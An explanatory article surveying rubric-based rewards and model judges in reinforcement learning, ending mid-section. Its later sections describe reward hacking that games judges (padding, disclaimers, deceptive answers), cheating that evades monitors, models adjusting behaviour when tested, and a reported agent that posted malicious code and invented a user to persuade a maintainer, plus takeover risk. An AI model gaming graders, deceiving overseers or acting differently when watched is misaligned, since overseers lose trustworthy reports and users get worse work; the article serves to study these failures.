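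Since 2025, researchers have increasingly used rubrics to reward open-ended work. A rubric is a list of weighted criteria, usually written for one prompt, and a model judge marks each answer against it. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (Chen, Han and colleagues, 2026) traces the idea to education, where rubrics help different teachers mark the same essay in the same way. Some rubrics score a few broad qualities, such as accuracy and clarity, on a scale. Others break the judgment into many small yes-or-no questions, which a model can answer more consistently.

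### From a list of criteria to a reward

Suppose someone asks a model about sudden chest pain. Before training starts, a doctor writes four criteria for this prompt and gives each a weight, which is negative if the criterion describes a fault.

| Criterion | Weight | Answer A | Answer B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tells the person to call emergency services | 5 | Yes | Yes |
| Asks about other symptoms, such as breathlessness | 3 | No | No |
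| Uses plain language | 2 | Yes | Yes |
| Recommends aspirin without mentioning allergies | −4 | No | Yes |

During training, the model writes several answers to the prompt. The judge receives the prompt, one answer and the criteria, and decides whether the answer meets each criterion. For a question about chest pain, the judge can check whether the answer mentions emergency services without being able to work out the right treatment.

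The marks then have to become one number. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, use this formula, where $w_k$ is the weight of criterion $k$, and $g_k$ is 1 if the judge finds that the criterion holds and 0 if it doesn't:

$$R = \frac{\sum_{w_k>0} w_k\,g_k + \sum_{w_k<0} |w_k|\,(1-g_k)}{\sum_k |w_k|}$$

An answer earns the weight of every good criterion it meets and every fault it avoids. The reward is the sum of these weights divided by the total weight, here 14, so it falls between 0 and 1. Answer A earns 5 and 2 points for the criteria it meets and 4 for avoiding the fault, so it scores 11/14, or 0.79. Answer B commits the fault and scores 7/14, or 0.5.

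A blank answer would score 4/14, or 0.29, just for avoiding the fault. This does little harm with GRPO, which compares answers only to others for the same prompt. If four answers score 11, 7, 7 and 4 out of 14, their advantages are +1.51, −0.10, −0.10 and −1.31, so the model learns from the differences even though no answer is perfect.

A weighted sum also lets good points make up for bad ones. An answer that meets all three good criteria but commits the fault scores 10/14, while an answer that only tells the person to call emergency services scores 9/14. If the fault could kill someone, the first answer should score lower. The developer can give the fault a larger weight or give no reward to any answer that commits it. *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026), a paper on an open model, describes giving zero reward to responses with fabricated citations or overconfident claims.

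### Do doctors have to write the criteria?

HealthBench, the best-known set of rubrics, was released as a test in May 2025. It consists of 5,000 medical conversations, and doctors wrote the criteria for judging a model's reply to each one. Two months later, in *Rubrics as Rewards*, Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) used rubrics of this kind as the reward in RL. They point out that an answer key is a rubric with a single criterion.

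Gunjal and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters, on about 20,000 medical prompts and, separately, about 20,000 science prompts. Paying experts to write that many rubrics would have been expensive, so they had OpenAI models write 7 to 20 criteria for each prompt, based on a reference answer. The models also labelled each criterion as essential, important, optional or a pitfall. A smaller model, GPT-4o-mini, was the judge.

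In the baseline, the same judge marked each answer from 1 to 10 without a rubric. The best rubric method beat it by up to 31% on HealthBench and 7% on GPQA-Diamond, a multiple-choice science test. These are relative gains, so a rise from 20% to 26% would count as 30%.

In the best method, the judge saw the whole rubric and gave one overall mark instead of a weighted sum. This avoids choosing exact weights but makes the mark harder to explain. Using one generic rubric for every prompt, with criteria such as being concise and containing correct information, worked less well than writing a rubric for each prompt. Much of the value therefore seems to come from knowing what a particular question requires.

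A further experiment compared rubrics by doctors with rubrics by models. Gunjal and colleagues trained on 3,500 HealthBench prompts and tested on 1,000 others:

| Training method | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Imitating reference answers, without RL | 20.4% |
| RL, judge's overall mark | 23.9% |
| RL, judge's overall mark with a reference answer to compare | 31.7% |
| RL, rubric by a model without a reference answer | 32.0% |
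| RL, rubric by doctors | 34.8% |
| RL, rubric by a model with a reference answer | 35.9% |

The difference between the last two rows is probably too small to show that models write better rubrics than doctors. But it suggests that a developer can pay experts for good answers and have a model write the rubric. Compared with the judge's unaided mark, a reference answer and a model's rubric each added about 8 points, and the two together added 12.

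An important weakness of the HealthBench gains is that GPT-4o-mini graded the answers in both training and testing. The test used doctors' criteria, but a model could still have learned what this judge tends to accept. Mahmoud and colleagues, three of whom also worked on *Rubrics as Rewards*, later found that GPT-4o-mini agreed with the majority of a panel of three much stronger models on 83% of medical criteria and 76% of scientific ones. The 7% gain on GPQA-Diamond is smaller but more trustworthy, because the questions have known answers.

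### Comparing answers with each other

Comparing two answers is often easier than giving either one a mark out of ten. Aggarwal and colleagues tested both methods for training a model, using 1,000 prompts from real users and a model of 1.7 billion parameters as both the student and the judge. On AlpacaEval, a test that adjusts for the length of answers, the student's win rate against a reference model's answers was 37.5% before training. Training on separate marks raised it to 40.1%, and training on comparisons instead raised it to 43.9%.

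The *Open Rubric System*, from Jia, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Open Rubric System*, at Alibaba, combines comparisons with rubrics. The criteria don't exist until the answers do. A model judge first identifies the important differences between two answers, then writes weighted criteria that address those differences. For each criterion $k$, it gives a mark $v_k$ from −2, if the first answer is much worse, to 2, if it is much better. The overall score is

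$$s = \frac{\sum_k w_k\,v_k}{\sum_k w_k}$$

Suppose three criteria have weights of 3, 2 and 1. If the first answer is much better on the first criterion, slightly worse on the second and equal on the third, its score is $(6 - 2 + 0)/6 = 0.67$.

Comparing every pair among eight answers would take 28 comparisons. Jia and colleagues make only seven, by choosing one answer at random and comparing each of the others with it. If the chosen answer is unusual, it can distort every score in the group.

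People control this system through a written guide that tells the judge how to create criteria, which ones matter most and which faults are unacceptable. To improve the general guide, Jia and colleagues had a model suggest edits and kept the versions that brought the judge's judgments closest to people's preferences on about 2,000 pairs of answers. Experts in a field can then study the judge's mistakes and add their own rules. None of this requires retraining the judge. Programs still check anything they can, such as a word limit.

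Jia and colleagues report the best results on four tests of reward models, and consistent improvements when the system replaced an ordinary reward model in RL. The RL results matter more, because a grader can do well on a fixed set of answers and still work poorly in training. Aggarwal and colleagues found that a reward model at the top of the rankings on one such test barely improved the mathematics of the model it was used to train.

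A doctor can read a fixed rubric and correct it before training begins, but can't review criteria that a model writes on the spot for each of several hundred thousand comparisons. The doctor can only correct the guide and hope that the judge follows it.

### Can a model learn to write better stories this way?

Fiction is a hard case for rubrics, because readers disagree about it and good writers break rules. Motwani and colleagues first checked whether a small model, Qwen3-4B, could recognise better stories than it usually writes. They had it write several stories for each prompt, compare every pair and choose the one that won most often. GPT-5.2, acting as an outside judge, preferred the winning stories to the model's ordinary ones more than half the time. The advantage grew when the model had more stories to choose from, and was larger for a model with 8 billion parameters. So the model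 had a generation-verification gap in fiction, at least by GPT-5.2's standards.

Training with a fixed rubric didn't make good use of that gap. The reward rose steadily, but the trained model's win rate against the starting model didn't consistently improve.

Motwani and colleagues therefore changed the rubric as training went on. They began with one criterion and added another every 100 steps. The newest criterion got half the weight and the older ones shared the rest equally, so with four criteria, each older one counted for 1/6. For each criterion, a story's reward was the share of the other stories in its group that it beat. A frozen copy of the starting model judged all the comparisons.

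Suppose a group of eight stories is scored on two equally weighted criteria. A story that beats five of the other seven on the new criterion and two on the old one gets $\tfrac12 \times \tfrac57 + \tfrac12 \times \tfrac27 = 0.5$. By the time the model has learned to exploit one criterion, another has become more important.

The model kept improving for more than 1,000 steps, while earlier methods levelled off within a few hundred. People preferred the trained model's writing to the starting model's 70.5% of the time. On a fiction test, GPT-5.2 chose the trained model's writing 73.9% of the time, compared with 57.5% for a model trained with a fixed rubric.

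The result with human judges is some of the best evidence that model judges can improve open-ended work, because the people weren't part of the training. But it only shows that the whole method beat no training. The evidence that changing the rubric helped comes from model judges and is mixed. On a second writing test, the starting model scored 77.0, the model trained with a fixed rubric scored 80.3, and the one trained with a changing rubric scored 80.9.

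Qwen3-4B is also a very small model, and a weak writer can presumably improve a lot with little effort. The leading models may need a judge that can recognise prose that is better than anything they normally write. Still, this training needed no new writing samples, human ratings or stronger judge. If fiction had lagged only because nobody can grade it, a grader that took so little to build should not have worked this well.

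### Training the judge as well

Developers can also train a model judge, as DeepSeek did with its verifier for proofs. In a second part of the study that compared graders for mathematical answers, Aggarwal and colleagues, mostly at Meta, used RL to train the judge before using it to train a student:

1. The student, Qwen3-1.7B, makes 16 attempts at each of a set of mathematics and physics problems.
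2. A stronger model labels each attempt right or wrong.
3. The judge, Qwen3-32B, reads an attempt, reasons about it and gives a verdict. It gets a reward of 1 if the verdict matches the label and 0 otherwise.
4. The trained judge grades the student's attempts at new problems, without an answer key, and these grades are the student's reward.

The student practised on 3,000 mathematics problems whose answers are too complicated for a rule-based checker. Its average score on five competition tests depended heavily on the grader:

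| Grader used to train the student | Average score |
|---|---|
| No further training | 35.2 |
| Best reward model that gives only a number | 36.1 |
| The student itself | 38.8 |
| Qwen3-32B without training as a judge | 41.9 |
| Qwen3-32B trained as a judge | 43.4 |

For comparison, a student model trained on easily checked problems with an answer key and a rule-based checker scored 39.6. Training with a good judge and no answer key therefore produced better results in mathematics than training with a simple program and an answer key, partly because the judge allowed training on harder problems.

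Most of the gain came from using a large judge that reasons before it gives a mark. Training the judge added just 1.5 points, and only when it used the student's own attempts. When Aggarwal and colleagues trained the judge on other models' attempts, the student did slightly worse than with the untrained judge. Training a judge as small as the student didn't help. This could be a problem for the leading developers, who don't have a much stronger model to judge their best one.

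Aggarwal and colleagues present the method as a single recipe for tasks that are easy, hard or impossible to check. Facebook Research's *Unified Post-Training via On-Policy-Trained Language Model as a Reward Model*, a summary of the work, adds that rubrics are a special case, since a judge that reasons can choose which criteria to apply. But in the experiments on uncheckable tasks, Aggarwal and colleagues didn't train a judge and instead had the student model compare its own answers.

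The results there were good but not clearly better than those of older methods. The win rate on AlpacaEval was 43.9%, compared with 43.0% for an ordinary reward model. On a test of creative writing, the student's score rose from 6.9 to 14.7, while another reward model raised it to 15.8. GPT-4.1 judged the creative writing, and high marks from such a judge don't always mean better answers. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) describes a strategy that earned high marks from both another model judge and GPT-4.1 in the same set of tests.

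The lack of a trained judge for uncheckable tasks matters because training a judge requires labels. In mathematics, a strong model can usually supply them by checking whether an attempt is right. A strong model could also grade answers to a request for advice, but the judge would then learn that model's preferences and mistakes. So the full method has worked where some kind of check already existed, and it is much less clear how well it would work elsewhere.

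### A hundred examples from experts

Experts can also grade a small sample of work and let a model turn their reasons into a rubric. Bansal, Amer and colleagues (2026) developed such a method at the investment company Vanguard in *Expert-Guided Rubrics as Dense Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning in Non-Verifiable Domains*. They used it to train a model that rewrites users' questions as search queries. In finance, a good rewrite can depend on regulations and on terms that only one company uses.

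Experts graded about 100 rewritten questions and explained their grades. The explanations became a rubric with four criteria:

- The rewrite keeps the meaning of the question (weight 0.35).
- It keeps important names, numbers and dates (0.25).
- It is specific enough to exclude irrelevant documents (0.25).
- It is a clean, single-line query (0.15).

A judge scores each criterion 0, 1 or 2. A rewrite that gets full marks except for a 1 on names, numbers and dates has a rubric score of $0.35 + 0.125 + 0.25 + 0.15 = 0.875$. Before training, Bansal and colleagues checked that the judge's scores matched expert grades it had not been given. They then combined the rubric score with an automatic measure of whether the search found passages containing the answer.

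The method was meant for finance, but the experiment used Natural Questions, a general collection of questions with known answers. This made the results easy to check. For each method, the table gives the share of questions where one of the top three passages contained the answer, and the share of training groups whose scores differed enough for GRPO to learn from them:

| Method | Answer in top three | Groups with a difference in score |
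|---|---|---|
| Original question, no rewriting | 71.9% | – |
| Rewriting, pass/fail reward | 68.0% | 6.5% |
| Rewriting, detailed search reward | 71.9% | 41.4% |
| Rewriting, search reward plus rubric | 74.0% | 44.6% |

The gain over the original question was only about 2 points, which is useful for a search system but hardly a breakthrough in expert work. Bansal and colleagues emphasise the 6-point gain over the pass/fail reward, but rewriting with that reward was worse than leaving the question unchanged.

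In the last two rows, the detailed search reward gave the model plenty of differences to learn from, but rewriting the question still worked no better than leaving it unchanged. Adding the rubric barely increased the number of useful groups, yet it improved the results. The experts' criteria probably helped the model learn which differences mattered.

The finance study also shows why developers may want to keep ordinary checks alongside a rubric. *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) similarly found that rewards from a model's judgments work best when added to verifiable rewards, and that even a few known answers made training more stable.

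### Better answers or better rubric scores?

A model trained on a rubric should get better at satisfying rubrics, so judging its answers in other ways gives more useful evidence of whether they have improved.

Some gains clearly don't depend on the judge used in training. Cohere's *Soft-SVeRL* describes turning instructions into checklists and having a model mark each item, which raised scores by up to 11.1 points on IFEval, where a program checks whether an answer follows the instructions. But such instructions never needed a model judge, so the gain is better evidence that the method works at all than that it works on open-ended tasks.

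In medicine, Mahmoud and colleagues found that grading answers with a rubric and judging them overall could favor different models. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model on 12,519 medical prompts, using a strong judge that agreed with their panel of three leading models on 92% of criteria. The panel then compared the trained model's answers with the starting model's. It preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts when it used the rubric, but preferred the starting model on 78.4% when it didn't.

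The trained model's answers were about one point more complete on a seven-point scale, but they were 0.85 points less accurate and 2.91 points less concise, and their overall quality fell by about a point. The answers met more of the rubric's criteria but contained more mistakes and padding, and most of this result was not due to the judge misreading the rubric.

This is how the gains look when sorted by what measured them:

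| Experiment | Work | Gain | Final judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gunjal and colleagues | Medicine | Up to 31%, relative to marks without a rubric | The judge from training, using doctors' rubrics |
| Mahmoud and colleagues | Medicine | Preferred on 85.8% of prompts | Three other models, with the rubric |
| Mahmoud and colleagues | Medicine | Preferred on at most 21.6% of prompts | The same three models, without the rubric |
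| Gunjal and colleagues | Science | Up to 7%, relative to marks without a rubric | Known answers |
| Bansal and colleagues | Search queries | 2.1 points, compared with no rewriting | Known answers |
| Motwani and colleagues | Fiction | Preferred in 70.5% of comparisons | People |

Motwani and colleagues also tried their changing rubric on medicine, where it improved the starting model's HealthBench score by 14.6% and outperformed rubrics written for each prompt. But Mahmoud and colleagues saw the same conflict between the rubric and the overall judgment on HealthBench. A higher HealthBench score is therefore weak evidence of better medical advice, even though doctors wrote the criteria.

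The models on the panel could be wrong too. They may mark down long answers more than a worried patient would, or undervalue an extra warning. But for fiction, at least, GPT-5.2's preferences were close to people's.

### What does a rubric change?

A rubric makes expert judgment affordable because the experts do their work before training. In the finance study, experts graded about 100 rewrites, and the training run then produced and scored about 632,000. A developer can also reuse the rubric in later runs.

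A rubric makes open-ended work more like mathematics with an answer key, because in both cases someone does the hard part in advance. This supports the view that developers' choices help determine where AI improves fastest, since medicine had no cheap grader of this kind until people decided to write one. But a rubric records only what its writers thought of and could put into words, so it can't settle whether an answer is right the way an answer key can.

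Rubrics also depend on experts agreeing. If two good doctors would give different advice, the rubric has to leave the point out or take a side. If it takes a side, training will teach the model to take that side every time. A better judge can't resolve the experts' disagreement, and the leading models on Mahmoud and colleagues' panel already matched experts' marks about as closely as experts have matched each other in similar studies.

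Other knowledge is hard to write down. An editor may know that a paragraph is dull without being able to state a rule that would have predicted it. Comparisons help because the editor only has to choose the better of two paragraphs, but the developer then needs a great many of these choices, as in RLHF.

Faults are especially hard to list. A doctor can name five facts that a good answer should include, but not every way an answer could mislead someone. Mahmoud and colleagues found that 90.2% of the weight in their rubrics rewarded the presence of something, such as a fact or a disclaimer, and only 8.6% rewarded correctness or the absence of a fault. The formula allows negative weights, but their training data had none. During training, the share of presence criteria that answers met rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share of correctness and fault criteria they met fell slightly, from 51.6%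 to 49.6%.

Developers might remove much of the conflict by giving more weight to accuracy and brevity. This would make the judge's task harder, because it can check whether an answer mentions a drug interaction more easily than whether the claim is true. Exploiting such weaknesses in a judge is a separate problem that a better rubric may not solve.

None of these medical gains comes from doctors comparing answers without a rubric. At ten minutes each, 300 such comparisons would take doctors 50 hours, far less time than writing rubrics for 5,000 conversations.

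## What goes wrong when a model does the grading?

Suppose 2% of a model's attempts at a task are good. A model judge passes all of these, but it also passes 5% of the bad ones. Out of 1,000 attempts, it passes 20 good ones and 49 bad ones. Only 29% of the rewarded attempts are good, even though the judge graded 95% of all attempts correctly.

In general, if a share $p$ of the attempts is good and the judge wrongly passes a share $f$ of the bad ones, the share of rewarded attempts that are good is

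$$\frac{p}{p + (1-p)f}$$

| Attempts that are truly good | Rewarded attempts that are good, if $f$ = 5% | The same, if $f$ = 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 95% | 99% |
| 10% | 69% | 92% |
| 2% | 29% | 67% |
| 0.1% | 2% | 9% |

A judge that works well when a model usually succeeds works badly when the model rarely does. This is a problem because several of Barber and Denain's interviewees would train on tasks with a pass rate as low as 2 or 3%. At a 2% pass rate, the judge must wrongly pass no more than about one in 440 bad attempts for 90% of the rewarded attempts to be good.

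### Why training makes it worse

Training could still work if these mistakes were random. The grader would pass good attempts every time and bad ones one time in 20, so over many attempts a good approach would still receive 20 times as much reward as a bad one. The model would learn more slowly, but it would still improve.

But a judge's mistakes usually have a cause, and a model can learn to produce it. Suppose all 49 bad attempts passed because of one trick, such as opening with an assurance that the answer is correct. The trick now earns the same reward as good work. If training makes both more common at the same rate, 29% of attempts will end up being good work and 71% will use the trick. The average reward will have risen from 6.9% to 100%. Every attempt will then pass, so GRPO will have no differences in reward to learn from, and nothing will push the model to drop the trick.

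Even that may be optimistic. The same trick can work on thousands of prompts, whereas each prompt needs its own good answer.

This is why a judge can be good enough for a benchmark and still fail as a reward. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* that a judge's mistakes on a fixed set of answers only add noise, but RL gives the model an incentive to exploit any systematic mistake.

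### The same model with two judges

In May 2026, Mahmoud and colleagues measured how much of this happens with rubrics. They trained Qwen2.5-7B twice on medical questions and twice on science questions, changing only the judge between the two runs in each field. The weak judge was GPT-4o-mini, the kind of cheap model developers commonly use for grading. The strong judge was GPT-OSS-120B, an open model that costs substantially more to run.

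A panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 then graded answers from every stage of training against the same rubrics. The panel played no part in the training, so any difference between its grades and the training judge's is due to that judge.

| Field and training judge | Marks that were too generous, before training | New passes that the panel rejected | Growth in length of answers | Change in overall quality |
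|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine, weak | 10.3% | 39%, rising to 65% | 4.1 times | −2.26 |
| Medicine, strong | 4.8% | 15–21%, no upward trend | 2.8 times | −0.95 |
| Science, weak | 19.8% | 63%, rising to 75% | 2.4 times | −1.65 |
| Science, strong | 5.5% | 19–28%, no upward trend | 1.6 times | −0.31 |

A "new pass" is a criterion that the training judge passes now but didn't pass 25 steps earlier. The panel rejects a new pass only if all three members reject it. The last column comes from judges who compared the trained model with the starting model on a seven-point scale, without seeing the rubric.

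With the weak judge, the reward rose until about the end of training. In medicine, the panel's score for the same answers rose from 0.25 to 0.38 by step 250 and then stopped improving. On HealthBench, which a different model graded, the score climbed from 21.4% to 29.3% at step 200, then slipped to 27.7% by step 450. So the model got slightly worse over more than half of the training run while its reward went up. With the strong judge, the HealthBench score reached 31.9% at step 350 and stayed close to that.

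The rise from 39% to 65% is slightly weaker evidence that the model is exploiting the judge than it appears. Once a model stops improving, genuine new passes become rare, so the judge's random mistakes make up a larger share of new passes even if the model isn't exploiting anything. The fall on HealthBench is harder to explain that way. The results also come from only one run for each combination of field and judge.

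Mahmoud and colleagues used models to sort 53,447 of the false passes by cause. In 36% of them, the criterion had several parts and the judge passed an answer that met only some. If a criterion requires an answer to recommend a heart scan and explain why, an answer that only recommends the scan might pass. In another 35%, the judge gave credit for something the answer only implied. In most of the rest, it accepted a related idea or the right general topic in place of a specific claim.

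The weak judge made about seven times as many of these mistakes as the strong one, but the different kinds of mistake occurred in nearly the same proportions. The strong judge seems to have the same weaknesses, though they lead to errors less often.

### When the judge is right and the rubric is wrong

A better grading model helps when the old one misapplied a sound criterion, but if the rubric omits something important, even a model that applies every criterion correctly can reward a worse answer.

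Mahmoud and colleagues separated the judge's mistakes from the rubric's omissions by changing one thing at a time. To find the judge's mistakes, they had the panel grade the same answers with the same rubric. To find what the rubric had omitted, they had the panel grade without it. The panel turned against the trained medical model only in this second comparison.

Replacing the weak judge with the strong one removed 58% of the quality loss in medicine and 81% in science. Some of the remaining loss probably still comes from the judge misreading, but the reversal in medicine happened even with three of the best available models applying the rubric. Even in science, where the loss was smallest, judges without the rubric preferred the trained model's answers only 37.6% of the time.

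The starting model could already satisfy the rubric fairly well. When Mahmoud and colleagues showed it the medical criteria along with the question, it scored 0.75 with the panel, about twice the highest score it reached by training with the weak judge. In normal training the model can't see the criteria, so it has to learn what rubrics tend to include, such as disclaimers. Training with the strong judge raised the share of disclaimer criteria the model met from 26% to 60%, a larger rise than for any other kind of criterion. A disclaimer is often appropriate, but a model can add one to any answer without knowing any more medicine.

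The two failures have different implications for the choice explanation. Developers can buy a more careful judge today, but they can't repair an omission until someone notices what is missing. In some fields, even experts may notice only after they have seen what the trained model does.

### Which repairs work?

A developer who can't afford a better judge can at least stop training earlier. The weak judge's score doesn't show when to stop, because it hardly stops rising. Mahmoud and colleagues found a signal in the student model itself. They had the model write answers with the rubric in view, then compared how likely it was to write those answers with and without the rubric. The gap between the two likelihoods shrinks as the model learns what the rubric rewards. In all four runs, the gap was smallest within 100 steps of the panel's highest score. A developer can use this signal to avoid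 the worst of the decline without paying for a panel, but it doesn't make the answers better than they were at the peak.

Adding more judges would help a lot if their mistakes were independent. If three judges each wrongly passed 5% of bad attempts, all three would pass only one bad attempt in 8,000. In the example with 2% good attempts, more than 99% of the rewarded attempts would then be good.

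In practice, model judges share many of their mistakes. Mahmoud and colleagues measured how well the panel agreed with medical experts on about 3,200 marks, with 100 as perfect agreement. The three members scored between 79.7 and 80.9 individually, and the panel scored 80.5 when all three had to reject a criterion. So the panel was no closer to the experts than its members were. The experts' own inconsistency may explain part of this, but the results show little sign that the models correct one another.

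Another repair is to let a program do as much of the marking as possible. Yu and colleagues, at Huawei, worked with questions about images, such as reading a chart or counting objects. Part of a good answer is then a number, a time or a position that a program can compare with the right value. Their system handles each criterion separately:

1. If a program can check the criterion, a model copies the relevant value out of the answer and the program compares it with the right one.
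2. If a program can't check it, the model acts as a judge and gives no credit, half credit or full credit.
3. If the answer fails an essential criterion, it gets no reward, however well it does on the others.

The model that copies out the student's answer is never given the correct answer, because it might copy that instead. It isn't given the image either, because it could work out the answer itself and credit the student with it.

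Yu and colleagues tested the grader on ordinary answers and on 1,000 that they had designed to fool it. The last three columns give the share of bad answers that wrongly earned credit:

| Grader | Accuracy on ordinary answers | No final answer | Wrong but plausible | Written to deceive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full system | 95.0% | 11.5% | 5.6% | 18.0% |
| Model can see the right value | 94.6% | 15.7% | 7.5% | 22.4% |
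| No program, only a model | 95.3% | 15.1% | 7.1% | 21.2% |

An accuracy test on ordinary answers would have shown no real difference between these graders. But using a program reduced false passes by 15–24%, depending on the kind of bad answer. That is a useful improvement, though deceptive answers still passed 18% of the time.

The grader also needed training. At first it agreed with the combined marks of several leading models on only 71.7% of criteria. Training it to imitate those marks raised agreement to 94.3%, and RL added another 0.7 points.

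Yu and colleagues then used the mixed grader to train a model with 30 billion parameters, and compared it with RL that used only direct checks of the final answer. On each of three sets of training tasks, the average score on 15 tests was 0.8 to 1.7 points higher with the mixed grader. The starting model scored 73.5, the best model trained with direct checks alone scored 77.4, and the best trained with the mixed grader scored 78.2. Training with direct checks alone also tended to level off or decline sooner.

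The mixed system differed from the simple one in several ways, so the gain may not come from combining the program and the judge. The tasks also had known answers. The result is decent evidence that a model judge can add something to a direct check, but little evidence about whether it can replace one.

There is less evidence for updating rubrics during training. Mahmoud and colleagues suggested it as a next step but didn't try it. In Motwani and colleagues' work on fiction, a changing rubric was far better than a fixed rubric on one test and barely better on another.

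Developers can also penalise the cheating they catch, but this can teach a model to cheat in ways that their monitor misses, according to Hu, Ward and colleagues (2026) in *Reducing Reward Hacking by Localizing Bad Behavior Instead of Penalizing It*. A monitor that works early in training may therefore miss cheating later. Hu and colleagues instead let the model learn from the cheating that the monitor catches, but confine that learning to a separate set of weights, which they delete after training. Deleting these weights can also prevent kinds of cheating that the monitor can't detect. So far they have tried this only with small models and simple monitors.

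### Direct checks can be gamed too

Reward hacking is much older than model judges. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild*, from 2016, describes an agent in a boat-racing game that circled to collect points instead of finishing the race. An ordinary program counted the points correctly, but the score left out the intended goal of finishing the race, much as a test suite can omit readability or a rubric can omit brevity.

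A model judge's mistakes differ from a grading program's mainly in degree. Anything in an answer might influence a model judge, whereas a program checks only what its author specified. There are therefore fewer ways to influence a program, and a developer who removes one can usually test that it is gone. The difference is large in mathematics, where rule-based checkers rarely accept a wrong answer, while one trained model accepted a single bracket as a correct answer.

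The gap between model graders and automatic checks is narrower in code. For 30% of the coding tasks that Liu and colleagues examined, an AI agent wrote a wrong fix that earned full reward. Answers written to deceive Yu and colleagues' model grader succeeded 18% of the time. These rates measure different things, but they suggest that a careful model grader isn't always easier to fool than a mediocre test suite. Having to use a model as the grader doesn't by itself make a field untrainable.

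### Do judges keep up with the models they grade?

Paul Christiano, who helped invent RLHF, thinks training for high scores could end very badly. In the first of three lectures in Toronto in November 2026, he warned of "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next 3 years". By a takeover he means that AI systems pursue goals and make the important decisions, and people can no longer stop them. Wells (2026) reports in *Driverless* that Christiano put the risk at roughly even odds if AI development continues as fast as possible.

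Training rewards a model for getting a high score, which is different from helping anyone. Field (2026), in *'Sock puppets'*, describes the worry that more complex systems are learning to game the grading. In *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments*, Gibbs (2026) reports Christiano saying that models can recognise when someone is testing them and already adjust their behaviour to what they think the evaluator is looking for.

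Christiano gives an example from a safety evaluation by the UK AI Security Institute, in which a Claude agent posted malicious code on GitHub to complete a challenge, then invented a second user to help persuade the project's maintainer that the code was reasonable. The agent was working around human objections to finish its task, but the example doesn't show whether model judges, direct checks or something else in training taught it to do so.

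Judges may improve along with the models they grade, because whatever makes a new model better at writing answers should also make it better at assessing them. Christiano partly accepts this argument. According to Patel's summary in *Paul Christiano* (2026), he expects better graders to help for the next few generations of models, but doesn't give any single current approach more than a 50% chance of keeping superintelligence under control.

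Cheap judges have improved. GPT-5-nano agreed with Mahmoud and colleagues' panel on 89% of medical criteria and 85% of science criteria, compared with 83% and 76% for GPT-4o-mini, which is about a year older. But both judges graded answers from the same small model. To keep up with the models they grade, newer judges must do as well on answers from newer models, which may contain subtler mistakes.

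Mahmoud and colleagues tested part of this by keeping the weak medical judge and training larger student models, with 14 and 32 billion parameters. For all three sizes, the share of new passes that the panel rejected began near 39% and rose by about 25 points. The larger models therefore didn't exploit the judge noticeably more than the small one did, which is mildly encouraging. But all three are small by 2026 standards, and none was trying to deceive anyone, as far as the experiment could show.

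Other results are less favourable. GPT-OSS-120B matched the medical experts' marks about as closely as the three leading models on the panel did, so better general ability had stopped producing closer agreement with experts. Aggarwal and colleagues gained nothing by training a judge as small as its student. Chen and colleagues say in their survey that evaluation methods have consistently lagged behind the models they are supposed to monitor.

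Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* attributes the bad behaviour of current models mainly to the grading of hard-to-check tasks in RL. Based on impressions from using the models, it also says they barely try on tasks that are very hard to check, such as conceptual writing. Weak training on such tasks could explain this as well as bad judges could, but one wouldn't expect it if judges could grade the work easily.

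Even a judge that keeps up may not resolve Christiano's worry. Meinke (2026), in *Alex Meinke's Shortform*, gives the example of a model that notices it could cheat on a coding test, reasons that the graders would probably catch it, and solves the problem properly. Another model might solve the problem properly without thinking about the graders. Both earn the reward for honest work, but the first might cheat once it expects to get away with it.

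## What can be done when the answer comes only after time, an experiment or events?

A forecast of rain for Friday can be checked without a model judge, but not until Friday. For many tasks, real outcomes will eventually provide a better grade than any judge could, but the grade may come too late to train on. This delay is the strongest argument for an intrinsic limit on checking. In *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, Wei says progress has been so much faster in the digital world than in the physical one because iteration is faster there.

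Suppose a developer wants to update a model 1,000 times. If each update has to wait for grades on the latest attempts, the delays add up quickly:

| Time to get a grade | 1,000 updates, one after another | 1,000 updates, with a new batch of attempts every day |
|---|---|---|
| 3 seconds | 50 minutes | – |
| 1 day | 2.7 years | 2.7 years |
| 6 months | 500 years | 3.2 years |
| 10 years | 10,000 years | 12.7 years |

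The times in the last column are much shorter because the waits overlap. With a six-month delay, the developer can send off new attempts every day, and after the first six months a set of grades arrives every day. But those grades are for answers from a model that has since had about 180 updates, and correcting an old mistake does little good if the model no longer makes it. With a ten-year delay, the developer would send off all 1,000 batches before the first grade arrived, so every attempt would come from the untrained model and none could build on the results of earlier ones.

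But some training needs far fewer than 1,000 updates. In Thinking Machines' *Forecasting with RL*, a recipe for training a model to predict events, most of the model's improvement comes in the first 64 updates. At one update a day, those would take about two months.

### Training on tomorrow's news

In *FutureWorld*, Han, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained models on real events as they happened. At eight each evening, they gave a small open model 500 questions about the next day, such as whether the high in Dallas would be 84–85°F. The model searched the web and made four forecasts for each question. The next evening, a program looked up the results, and the researchers used them to update the model with reinforcement learning.

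The reward was based on the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the forecast and the result. If a model gives an event an 80% chance and it happens, the score is $(0.8 - 1)^2 = 0.04$. If it doesn't happen, the score is 0.64. Lower is better, and a forecaster who always answers 50% scores 0.25.

Han and colleagues did this with three models for eight days. Accuracy generally improved, and so did calibration, meaning events given a 70% chance happened closer to 70% of the time. So RL can work despite a one-day delay.

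Delay does make the training much smaller. Each of Han and colleagues' models made 16,000 forecasts, of which roughly 10,000 were graded. DeepSeek's R1-Zero run also took about eight days but used 5.3 million graded attempts. The difference is partly due to hardware, since Han and colleagues had two graphics processors and DeepSeek had 512.

About 36% of the questions had no result available the next evening, and Han and colleagues discarded them. This could bias the training. If organisers often postpone events without announcing it promptly, the training data will contain too few postponements and the model will underestimate how likely they are. Han and colleagues leave longer delays to future work.

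### Events that have already happened

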